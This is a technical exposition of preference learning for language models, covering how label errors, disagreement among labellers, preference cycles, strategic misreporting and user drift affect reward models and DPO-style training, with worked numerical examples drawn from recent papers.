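Now suppose one answer is correct and the other is wrong but sounds convincing. Labellers can check the answers 30% of the time, and then 90% of them prefer the correct one. Otherwise, only 30% do. The correct answer wins

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48, or 48% of comparisons.

The reward gap settles at −0.08, so the gradient pushes the policy towards the wrong answer. The wrong answer has about a 62% chance of winning a majority of 100 comparisons, and is almost certain to win a majority of 10,000. Helping labellers check answers works better than adding labels, because they choose the correct answer more often than the wrong one once they can check more than a third of the time.

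Length may mislead people in this way. For 300 comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers rewrote the weaker answer to reverse which one was longer, then had returning annotators judge the pairs again. Under the researchers' assumptions, length accounted for about 66% of the annotators' original above-chance preference for the better answers. But Bansal and colleagues found no clear difference in length between the answers that people chose and those they rejected.

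In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators scored requests 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. Another explanation is that someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing annotators for inconsistency could also exclude a minority with settled but unusual views.

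The effect of mistakes also depends on which comparisons people get wrong. In Wu's experiment, reversing the 30% of labels with the narrowest margins changed the small reward model's preference on 40% of pairs, while reversing the 30% with the widest margins changed it on 23%. Real mistakes probably cluster on close pairs, but the experiment was harsher than real labelling because it reversed every label in the chosen group. People who find a pair difficult should still choose correctly about half the time.

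### Conservative and robust DPO

Ordinary DPO treats every recorded choice as correct. Conservative DPO, from a 2023 note by Mitchell, treats it as correct with probability 1 − e. Write L for the ordinary loss on a choice. The new loss is

(1 − e) × L(recorded choice) + e × L(opposite choice).

This lowers the model's target for a recorded choice from 1 to 1 − e. If a pair has only one label, the gap settles at log((1 − e) / e), or 1.39 at e = 0.2, instead of growing without limit. The method limits overconfidence but does not correct the labelling errors. If errors have already reduced the share of labels favouring A to 74%, the method lowers the target further, to 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.2 = 0.644. The gap then settles at 0.59, further from the true 2.20 than the 1.05 of ordinary DPO.

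Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite loss instead of adding it, and rescale:

[(1 − e) × L(recorded choice) − e × L(opposite choice)] / (1 − 2e).

This works because the corrected loss, averaged over the possible errors, equals the loss that clean labels would have given. With probability 1 − e the label is right, and the bracket is (1 − e)L(true) − eL(false). With probability e the label is wrong, and the bracket is (1 − e)L(false) − eL(true). In the average, the L(false) terms cancel and L(true) has the coefficient (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e, so dividing by 1 − 2e leaves L(true). For the example pair, the target becomes (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9, and the gap returns to 2.20.

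The correction increases variance. At e = 0.2, a label for A counts as 1.33 votes for A and a label for B as −0.33. The spread of the corrected votes grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e), which is 1.67 at e = 0.2, 5 at e = 0.4 and 10 at e = 0.45. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned policy grows by the same factor, provided the policy is simple enough and the data varied enough. The number of comparisons needed grows by the square of that factor, to about 2.8, 25 and 100 times as many. If a flexible model has only one label for a pair, and that label is for A, its target at e = 0.2 is 1.33. No probability can be that high, so training keeps widening the gap between A and B unless something stops it, such as a limit on the parameters, which the proof assumes.

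In their main test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 comparisons, 40% of which they had randomly reversed. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. With a separate reward model, the corresponding scores were 0.78, 0.87 and 0.94. These conditions favour the robust method, because the errors were random and the researchers had set the rate themselves.

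The error rate in Anthropic's dialogue data was unknown, so they tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and kept 0.1, which predicted held-out labels best. On a 7-billion-parameter model, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. They chose the error rate using robust DPO and reused it for conservative DPO, which may have disadvantaged conservative DPO. The held-out labels also come from people who make mistakes, so the rate that predicts them best may not be the true error rate.

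Neither method can restore a majority for the correct answer that wins only 48% of comparisons. Both leave the majority on the same side whenever the assumed error rate is below one half. Turning a true 90% into 48% would take a single rate of 52.5%. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a more general model with separate error rates for the two directions. A 47% error rate on preferences for the correct answer, with no errors in the other direction, could explain the example. But setting those rates requires knowing which of the two answers misleads people.

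### Error rates that depend on the example

A single rate also ignores the fact that some comparisons are harder than others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each comparison its own rate. Their flipping-aware DPO leaves the labels alone and adds the errors to the model's prediction. If the policy implies probability p for the recorded choice, the loss is

−log[(1 − 2e)p + e],

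where e is now specific to that comparison. With the right e, training settles when the predicted rate of recorded choices, errors included, matches the observed rate. For the example pair that again gives p = 0.9. Chowdhury and colleagues had rejected a version of this loss with one shared rate because its average differs from the clean loss. Xu and colleagues prove that its minimum is nevertheless in the same place if the error rates are right.

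The flipping-aware loss also limits the influence of implausible labels. Ordinary DPO pushes towards a recorded choice with strength 1 − p, and the flipping-aware loss multiplies this by (1 − 2e)p / ((1 − 2e)p + e). If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 5% and e = 0.2, the push falls from 0.95 to 0.12. Robust DPO would raise it to 1.28. Discounting surprising labels helps when the model is right, but it also weakens correct labels that would fix the model's errors.

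Xu and colleagues estimate e with a logistic regression on features of each pair: the answers' lengths, how predictable their text is to the model, and the rewards the model implies for them. Training alternates between updating this error model and updating the policy. Their proof that the error model converges assumes that the policy already predicts the true preferences accurately.

They tested flipping-aware DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by an AI system, after reversing up to 40% of the labels. With 40% reversed, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with flipping-aware DPO picked the better answer in 70.8% of clean test pairs, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO, 53.9% for conservative DPO and 47.7% for robust DPO. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with flipping-aware DPO had a win rate of 68.5% over the starting model, compared with 56.1% for both ordinary and conservative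 DPO and 55.9% for robust DPO.

These large gains depend on how the researchers created the errors. They computed a flip probability from the same kinds of features that the method uses and reversed every label above a threshold. The errors therefore followed a learnable rule, and the small model was no less accurate at 40% errors than at 10%. To make the test harder, they gave the error model only the length features. Without added errors, flipping-aware DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO (73.1% against 68.2%), but the win rates were almost equal (66.9% against 67.0%). Correcting for the wrong kind of error is also risky, since robust DPO did worse than chance on the small model's hardest test.

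### Weighting labellers by reliability

If several people label each pair, their agreement can show whose labels to trust. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, start with a guess at the true preference for each pair. They then estimate how often each labeller chooses A, B or a tie for each possible true preference. They use these estimates to revise the guesses, giving more weight to accurate labellers, and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing. The procedure improves the fit at every step but may end at a local optimum.

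Suppose a labeller who is right 90% of the time picks A, and two others who are each right 60% of the time pick B. If they err independently and A and B are equally likely beforehand, the odds for A are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, so the first labeller's vote outweighs the other two. After settling the labels, Huang and colleagues drop the pairs they judge to be ties and give more weight to those on which reliable labellers agree. This weighting is mild, because an evenly split pair still gets a weight of one half and every weight is below 1.

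They compared the method with DPO trained on equally weighted votes, using 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, and from 35.6% to 38.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a conversation benchmark, after correcting for length. A Qwen model's Arena-Hard score fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gain came with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, where Qwen's AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 69.1% to 85.4% before the length correction.

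Removing the reliability estimates but keeping the weights lowered Llama's Arena-Hard score to 42.5%, while removing only the weights gave 45.4%, so most of the benefit comes from the revised labels. Part of the benefit may come simply from leaving out difficult pairs, since the method classed 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting. Dropping the pairs annotators felt least confident about, without estimating anyone's reliability, raised the score to 45.2%, about half the full gain.

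A second dataset, HelpSteer2, does not identify its labellers. Huang and colleagues used each annotation's position in the record as a stand-in for the labeller's identity and still raised Llama's Arena-Hard score from 35.0% to 36.7%. They take this as evidence that the positions reflect real differences in quality. The gain could equally mean that the method helps for reasons other than finding reliable people. Even with real identities, the estimates were unstable for labellers who had judged only a few pairs.

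### Can the labels reveal their own error rate?

All these corrections need an error rate, either supplied or estimated from the data. With one label per comparison, the data give only the observed rate, which depends on two unknowns, p and e. A rate of 74% fits a 90% preference with 20% errors, a 74% preference with no errors, or a unanimous preference with 26% errors. If labellers make no mistakes and are sincerely divided 74 to 26, assuming 20% errors wrongly doubles the reward gap.

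More labels per pair can help if each pair has one right answer. Suppose there are three unknowns: how often A is right, how often labellers choose B when A is right, and how often they choose A when B is right. Two labels per pair provide two facts, how often a label favours A and how often both do. A third label adds how often all three do. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof that two labels are insufficient and three are enough. The labels must be independent given the right answer, as *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) makes explicit.

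Even then, there is a mirror-image solution in which every answer is reversed and people who err 20% of the time are estimated to err 80% of the time. Both solutions fit the labels equally well. Choosing between them requires an assumption, usually that most labellers are right more often than not. A similar problem arises in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025), which multiplies the reward gap by a labeller's reliability and learns both. Reversing the sign of both leaves every prediction unchanged. The paper rules this out by fixing part of the reliability formula in advance, and it proves convergence only from a starting point near the truth.

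That assumption fails when labellers make the same mistakes. In the earlier example of the persuasive wrong answer, if 30% of labellers always check and the rest never do, the wrong answer wins by 52 to 48 every time in a large panel. An estimate that starts from the majority gives the careful labellers a reliability of 10% and the others 70%. It then counts a careful labeller's vote for the correct answer as evidence against that answer. Other questions can prevent this if the majority gets them right and they show who is careful, but not if the same bias affects the whole dataset.

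Error rates that vary freely between examples are harder still to estimate. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) notes that the labels alone cannot determine these rates, and assumes that similar examples have similar rates. *CleanRM* (2026) combines a small set of clean labels with an assumption that each example has close neighbours of both kinds.

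Some methods look for individual errors instead, by flagging labels to which the model assigns a low probability. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) observes that this would work well if the true preference model were available, but that model is what training is supposed to find. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), researchers reversed 20% of labels at random and used the policy to estimate how likely each label was to be wrong. A reversed label received a higher error estimate than an untouched one about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The average estimates were 47% for reversed labels and 20% for the rest, so the method misses many errors and treats many untouched labels as suspect. Some of those untouched labels may be wrong, since the original data also contains mistakes.

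Assuming label errors that do not exist also makes results worse. In simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) with no flipped labels, a method given perfect labels had a relative error of 0.162. The proposed method had an error of 0.178, while three methods that assume some flips had errors between 0.250 and 0.722. But the simulation set aside 20% of the comparisons for validation with clean labels, which a developer would have to pay for.

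A cheaper check is to show labellers some pairs twice to see whether their answers change. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) finds that this often assesses a labeller better than comparison with an expert does, because two people may disagree without either being careless. But it can't detect a mistake that a labeller makes every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

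Detecting such mistakes takes outside evidence. A developer could ask labellers to judge 400 of their comparisons again, with enough time and help to check the answers and without seeing their first choices. If 20% of the original labels turn out to be wrong, the estimate has a standard error of 2 percentage points. For the pair with an observed rate of 74%, the corrected gap is 2.20 if the error rate is 20%, 1.95 if it is 18%, and 2.56 if it is 22%. At a true error rate of 40%, the same pair would have an observed rate of 58%, and the correction would be much more sensitive to a 2-point error in the estimate. Assuming 38% errors gives a gap of 1.61, while assuming 42% gives a target of 1, so the gap grows without limit.

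## Labellers who want different things

Labels can conflict even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose 55% of labellers rank three answers a, b, c, from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them b, c, a. Each labeller gives the same ranking every time. But in the pooled data, 55% of the labels comparing a and b favour a and 45% favour b, the same split that one inconsistent labeller could produce.

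Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context. The term covers anything that affects a labeller's choice but is not part of the reward model's input, including random mistakes. Here it is the group a labeller belongs to, but it can also be the instruction the labeller was following. In one set of Anthropic's published comparisons, workers chose the more helpful reply, and in another they chose the less harmful one. The input to a reward model trained on both sets does not show which set a comparison came from.

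### Training ranks answers by their average win rate

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory that here equals an answer's average win rate against the alternatives. The theorem assumes that developers choose pairs of answers uniformly at random and collect unlimited labels, that the reward model can give each answer any score, and that a penalty on large scores guarantees a single best fit.

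For each rival, training adjusts an answer's score in proportion to its observed win rate minus its predicted win rate. Without the penalty, training stops when these differences add up to zero, so the answer's predicted win rates have the same total as its observed ones. Predicted win rates rise with the score, so the answer with the highest score also has the highest observed total. The penalty pulls harder on higher scores but does not change the order.

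For the two groups above, the win rates are:

| Answer | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| b | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| c | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Training therefore picks b, although a majority prefers a to each rival. With a negligible penalty, b's fitted score is 0.53 above a's, and a's is 0.99 above c's. The reward model predicts that b will beat a 63% of the time, but the true figure is 45%. The error arises because everyone prefers b to c, and a single score per answer can reflect that only by raising b relative to a as well.

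Labellers who shared one Bradley-Terry reward could not produce this table. If they preferred a to b and b to c, they would prefer a to c by at least as wide a margin as either. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, call such preferences strongly transitive. They study identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that rewards an answer for its win rate against sampled alternatives. When preferences are strongly transitive, IPO ranks the answers correctly whichever ones the developer samples. When they are not, the choice of samples can in some cases put the best answer in any position except last.

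### The winner depends on what the model generates

If the model stops producing c, labellers compare only a and b, and a wins with a reward gap of 0.20. The switch comes before c disappears completely. Suppose c makes up a share m of the sampled answers. Against a and b, answer a does better than b by 5 percentage points, while against c, it does worse by 45 points. The average win rate of b therefore exceeds that of a by

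0.45m − 0.05(1 − m) = 0.5m − 0.05,

which is positive only if m is above 10%.

Training itself can push c below that level. Suppose the reference model finds the three answers equally likely, β is 0.5, and each round trains a new reward model only on the current policy's answers. After one round, the policy gives b 72% of the time, a 25% and c 3%. Because c is rare in the next round's comparisons, a scores higher than b, and the policy shifts to giving a 56% of the time and b 43%, even though no labeller's ranking has changed. Pooling equal numbers of comparisons from both rounds would have kept b in front.

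Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, looked for this sensitivity in 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each option and calculated the Borda ranking under different sampling rates. They found rates that changed the ranking in 306 of 1,519 questions and the top option in 136. In half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. Because they searched for rates that would change the result, these figures count the questions where a change is possible and don't measure how often ordinary sampling causes one.

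### Why anonymous labels cannot reveal the average

Many people would want training to maximise the average benefit to users. Borda count ranks answers in the same order as the average if individual differences from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, apart from some unusual distributions. The two orders can differ if a minority cares much more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If mentioning the grant makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20% better off by 10 units each, the average user gains 1.2 units, but 80% of the labels are still against mentioning it.

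More labels would not solve this. Suppose 80% of labellers have a reward gap of 0.62 in favour of A and pick A 65% of the time, while the other 20% have a gap of 2.94 in favour of B and pick A 5% of the time. Together they pick A 53% of the time, but their average gap is 0.09 in favour of B. If every labeller had a gap of 0.12 in favour of A, they would also pick A 53% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any preference model in which the chance of choosing an answer varies continuously with the gap, no method can recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons.

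Training can also favour an answer that few people value much. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third have the reverse preferences, and the rest value medium summaries at 1 and long and short ones at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the others. If the reference anchor is weak enough, this small lead makes the policy produce almost only medium summaries.

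### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose three equal groups of labellers have the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. A reward that matched these majorities would need r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which is impossible. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no exact ties, a reward can match every majority preference only if there is no such cycle.

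Each answer here wins half its comparisons on average, so a fitted reward model gives all three the same score and training doesn't move the policy away from the reference. But if the groups are slightly unequal, at 34%, 33% and 33%, a has the highest average win rate, at 50.5%, and a policy without an anchor ends up giving only a. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, simulated three internally consistent groups whose combined preferences were cyclic. Training typically settled on a single option, even with a continually updated reward model.

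It is unclear how common cycles are in practice. Liu and colleagues found that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three answers produce one. They also prove that with at least three labellers who rank answers at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. The proof allows some answers to be more popular than others only within fixed limits, and real answers to a factual question may differ in quality far more than those limits allow. A cycle among poor answers also does little harm if one good answer beats them all.

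### Why self-play goes round in circles

One response to cycles is self-play, which drops the reward model and trains the policy to beat its own current answers. In the version by Swamy and colleagues, the reward for an answer is its win rate against other answers from the same model. Each update multiplies an answer's probability by exp(step size × win rate), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

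Suppose the three equal groups judge a policy that produces response a 60% of the time and b and c 20% of the time each. Against this mixture, a wins 50% of comparisons, b wins 43% and c wins 57%. The update makes c more likely and b less likely, and barely changes a, so the policy moves around the even mixture instead of towards it. As c becomes common, b starts to win more often and becomes more common in turn, followed by a.

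Chen and colleagues work out when such swings persist. Let α be the extent to which the reference follows the latest model (0 if it stays fixed, 1 if it is always the latest model) and let λ be the share of compared answers drawn from the current model. For IPO with the two-to-one cycle and an even mixture as the fixed reference, a policy close to the even mixture keeps oscillating if

α² + λ² / (108β²) > 1.

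When the reference is simply the latest model (α = 1), the policy never settles, however strong the anchor (β). If all answers come from the current model, the policy oscillates when β is below 0.22 with a reference that is 90% the latest model, but only when β is below 0.096 with a fixed reference. A separate theorem guarantees that, with a fixed reference, the policy converges from any starting point if β is above 0.144. Drawing half the answers from a fixed source halves both fixed-reference thresholds.

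In simulations on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, the swings grew as the reference followed the model more closely or the anchor weakened. The same changes made the policy concentrate on one answer when preferences were strongly transitive. These simulations updated probabilities over four answers and did not train a language model. The researchers created the preferences by comparing each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness, so the number of cycles they found is weak evidence of how often people's preferences are cyclic.

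### What a reference anchor adds to the preference game

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy produces an answer, and its payoff is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers its answer to the other's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can increase its payoff by changing alone. With three equal groups and no anchor, both policies give each answer a third of the time. With groups of 34%, 33% and 33%, the equilibrium shifts only slightly, and both policies give answers a, b and c 34%, 32% and 34% of the time.

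Without an anchor, a preference game can have several equilibria. Munos and colleagues charge each policy β times its divergence from the reference and prove that exactly one equilibrium remains. The penalty makes the payoff strictly concave in a policy's own probabilities, so there is only one best response to any given opponent. If two different equilibrium policies existed, both would be best responses to the same opponent, because equilibrium policies in a game of this kind are interchangeable. The solution satisfies

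π(y) ∝ reference(y) × exp(win rate of y against π / β).

The trained model favours answers that labellers tend to prefer over its own mix of answers, weighted by how likely the reference model was to give each one. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that game theorists call this a quantal response equilibrium.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* explains that when β is small, no rival policy can win much more than half of its comparisons against this solution. A larger β weakens the guarantee, because it applies to comparisons made after the policies' penalties are deducted. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves that the solution also never includes an answer to which the reference gives zero probability.

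The equilibrium policy can still give people answers they dislike. In the even three-way cycle, each person gets their least favourite answer a third of the time. With the 55% and 45% groups and a very weak anchor, the policy always gives answer a, which the 45% group likes least. Liu and colleagues show that without an anchor or ties, the equilibrium mixes answers only if no single answer beats all the others. It can therefore include minorities' preferred answers in a cycle, but when there are only two answers, it never gives the one preferred by a 49% minority.

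Even when the solution is unique, training may not reach it. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of all the policies produced during self-play approaches an equilibrium of the game without an anchor, but the latest policy may keep circling. Munos and colleagues avoid this with Nash-MD, which trains against a blend of the current policy and the reference. Its latest policy provably converges, and after T updates its divergence from the solution is at most 8 / (β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates. The proof assumes exact win rates and a separate probability for every answer. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when preferences must be learned from samples, the harm from insufficient exploration in standard iterative training can grow exponentially with 1/β as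 the anchor weakens. It proposes an algorithm that explores deliberately to avoid this.

The practical evidence is modest. On a summarisation task, a language model acting as judge preferred the best Nash-MD policy to an ordinary RLHF policy in 59.8% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove Nash-MD is better, because the two methods used different learned models of preference. Swamy and colleagues found that when they flipped labels at random, self-play sometimes did noticeably worse than reward-model training. Fitting a reward model averages out random errors, and their self-play method didn't include that step.

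### Learning how much people disagree

A reward model can output a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version of distributional preference learning, introduced by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model gives answer a a mean score μ(a) and a standard deviation s(a), and the predicted chance that a labeller prefers a to b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels. This second version can reproduce the win rates of the 55% and 45% groups exactly. It gives a a 55% chance of the top score and a 45% chance of the bottom one, and always puts b above c in between. Developers can then see that a divides people. Choosing by median score gives a, while guarding against the worst outcomes gives b.

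Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They measured what fraction of the variation in scores came from differences between answers rather than from the spread of scores for each answer. In the version with means and standard deviations, the fraction was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The lower fraction shows that the method detected the conflict without any data on which instruction the workers had followed.

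The researchers also tested prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one in 25.1% of cases. The version with fixed score levels did so in 32.1% of cases when it ranked answers by their mean score. When it ranked them by the 1st percentile of each answer's scores, the rate fell to 13.4%, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The researchers tested only reward models, not chatbots trained with them. The learned spread of scores also depends on assumptions about its shape, since anonymous labels are not enough to determine the average.

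### Recording who gave each label

Even a little information about labellers helps, such as which judgements came from the same person. In the earlier example, where 53% of labels favoured A, labellers with identical preferences would pick A twice in a row 28% of the time (0.53²). In the divided population, this would happen 34% of the time, because people who pick A once are more likely to pick it again. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of judgements from the same person to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people, then correct DPO for that variation. In a simulation with three user types, ordinary DPO favoured compromise answers, while the corrected version moved towards those with the highest average reward. The correction is approximate, and the simulation worked best with a stronger correction than the theory prescribes.

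Developers can recover the average reward gap between two responses exactly if they record user types and have every type label every pair. Suppose two equally common types have reward gaps, A minus B, of +1 and −3. Both pick A in 3.5% of cases and both pick B in 25.6%. The logarithm of the ratio of the first figure to the second is −2, the sum of the two gaps, so the average gap is −1. This works because each type's Bradley-Terry odds of picking A are the exponential of its gap, so multiplying the odds adds the gaps. Shirali and colleagues turn this into a loss that trains the policy directly on unanimous labels. With unlimited data, minimizing this loss gives the best policy for the average reward, a property called consistency.

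The loss discards every case in which the types disagree, about 71% of the data in this example. If ten types were all indifferent between two answers, they would agree by chance only 0.2% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model with more than three types, any consistent loss that depends on the answers only through the policy's and the reference's probabilities must ignore disagreements. A developer who trains the policy directly therefore has to choose between eventually reaching the right answer and using labels efficiently.

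The researchers tested unanimous labels on an 8-billion-parameter language model, using three simulated types of labeller who preferred long, short or medium text. They sampled the types' choices for each pair repeatedly until all three agreed. Training on these labels raised the policy's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7% of test pairs, and a reward model's agreement from 89.6% to 93.9%. The test does not account for the cost of paying real labellers for every attempt.

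Training a separate reward model for each type of labeller avoids the conflict. Developers can average the models' scores, use the averages to relabel the comparisons, and train the policy on the result. This method uses all the data and is consistent if each type's rewards can be learned, but it requires training and storing several models. It also gives less weight to types that label carelessly, because random mistakes shrink the gaps between their learned rewards.

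If the developer knows a user's type when answering, averaging may be unnecessary. The 55% group could get a and the 45% group could get b, so everyone would get their first choice. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may still be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

### Labellers who misreport what they want

Borda count gives people a reason to lie. Members of the 55% group prefer a, but training picks b because everyone ranks b above c. If more than 35% of all labellers falsely claim to prefer c to b, b's average win rate drops below a's 55% and a wins. This would need many labellers who understand the training method, but one person can still shift an average rating. If four people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a fifth honestly rates it 7, the average is 6.2. By reporting 10, the fifth person raises it to 6.8, closer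 to their real view.

Hao and Duan study labellers who want as much influence as possible over many rounds. Taking the median report is a common defence against exaggeration, but they show that it fails here, because labellers gain by guessing which report will be the median. They propose changing each labeller's weight after every round:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error).

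Here α is a step size. Labellers report the probability that one answer is better than another. The developer later learns from customers' experience whether it was, recorded as 1 or 0, and the error is the difference between the report and this outcome. Labellers minimise their expected squared error by reporting honestly. For example, someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1. Hao and Duan prove that the method's average disadvantage relative to relying on the best labeller from the start shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Weighting labellers equally or taking the median of their reports does not achieve this. Hao and Duan's simulations used randomly generated preferences and outcomes.

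The method works if there is a correct answer for labellers to predict. If customers want different things, it rewards labellers for predicting what the majority prefers. Suppose 55% of customers prefer a to b, and labellers report their own preference as 0 or 1. Those who prefer b then have an average squared error of 0.55, compared with 0.45 for those who prefer a. With 100 labellers and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.20. By the end, a labeller who prefers b has only about 11% of the weight of one who prefers a. The developer would then largely ignore the preferences of 45% of the population, even though labellers reported them honestly.

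### Whose preferences should count

Better data can show which groups exist, what each prefers and, under further assumptions, how strongly, but it cannot settle whether the model should give a or b. One could choose a because the majority prefers it, or b because it is nobody's last choice. Maximising average satisfaction would favour b if the 55% group only slightly preferred a while the 45% group strongly disliked it, but calculating that average requires comparing the strength of different people's feelings.

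Shirali and colleagues use the average partly for a statistical reason. Comparisons reveal only the differences between one person's rewards, so adding 5 to all of that person's rewards would change neither their choices nor the order of the averages. It could, however, change which group counts as worst off, and therefore the result of a rule that maximises that group's reward. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages avoid this problem. The proof limits what developers can calculate from comparisons alone, but it does not show that helping the worst-off is a bad aim. It also does not require equal weights. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of weights a social and policy question, in which a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

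Giving extra weight to strong feelings would help the low-income students who need to know about the Pell Grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The choice of labellers also matters. In the college example, high-income families gave most of the feedback because they were most of the company's customers. Even a method that perfectly recovered the customers' average reward would leave out students who had never used the product.

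## User groups that replace one another

Students who have never used the college assistant have not affected its training. If a scholarship programme brought in thousands of them next year, the feedback would change even though nobody had changed their mind and the model had not caused the change. This kind of drift, which comes from outside the training loop, can leave a model lagging behind its users' preferences, alternating between those of different groups, or stuck on those of an earlier group. Drift that the model causes needs a separate analysis.

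### Why the feedback changes

Suppose 90% of January's responses favour brief answers, but only 30% of June's do. New users who like detail may have arrived, or the same users may have come to prefer detail. The same users may also have stopped asking for facts and started asking for help with essays, where they always wanted detail.

January's data may still be useful, depending on why the feedback changed. If people changed their minds, the data is out of date. If new users arrived, it still describes the earlier users, who may come back. If the requests changed, every January label is still correct for the request it was about.

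To find the cause, a developer can first sort responses by type of request. Suppose users prefer brief answers to 90% of factual questions and 30% of essay requests. If factual questions fall from 80% of requests to 20%, the overall preference for brevity falls from 78% to 42%, but the rate for each type of request stays the same. If the rates for each type have changed, the developer can ask January's users to repeat some of their comparisons. Some will answer differently even if their preferences haven't changed, since people who judged the same pairs three days apart repeated their choice only 68% of the time. A consistent shift towards detail, however, would mean that users have changed their minds.

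A system cannot follow a change in preferences without feedback on what it does. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if preferences can switch even once, an agent that never uses feedback after acting makes errors in proportion to the number of rounds. An agent that corrects itself after the first error following each switch makes errors only in proportion to the number of switches. In *PREFER* (2026), the learned preferences lagged even with feedback when a simulated reader of review summaries gradually shifted interest from one aspect of a product to another. A version that chose its evidence partly at random recovered better than one that did not, probably because it kept testing aspects it had rated as unimportant.

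### How large a step to take

Let a single number x describe one property of the model, such as how detailed its answers are. One group of users wants x = +1 and another wants x = −1. The groups take turns, each giving 20 responses at a time. After each response, x moves a fraction s of the way to the value that group wants.

The distance to the current group's target shrinks by a factor of 1 − s with each response, and by q = (1 − s)²⁰ over a block of 20. Once the pattern repeats, the model starts each block at a distance m from zero on the wrong side and ends it at the same distance on the right side. Its distance from the target therefore falls from 1 + m to 1 − m, so

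1 − m = (1 + m)q, which gives m = (1 − q) / (1 + q).

The model ends each block 0.78 from zero with s = 0.1 (q = 0.12), but only 0.10 from zero with s = 0.01 (q = 0.82). The smaller step averages the two groups better but follows a lasting change more slowly. If one group leaves for good, the model needs about 69 responses to cover half the remaining distance, compared with 7 for the larger step.

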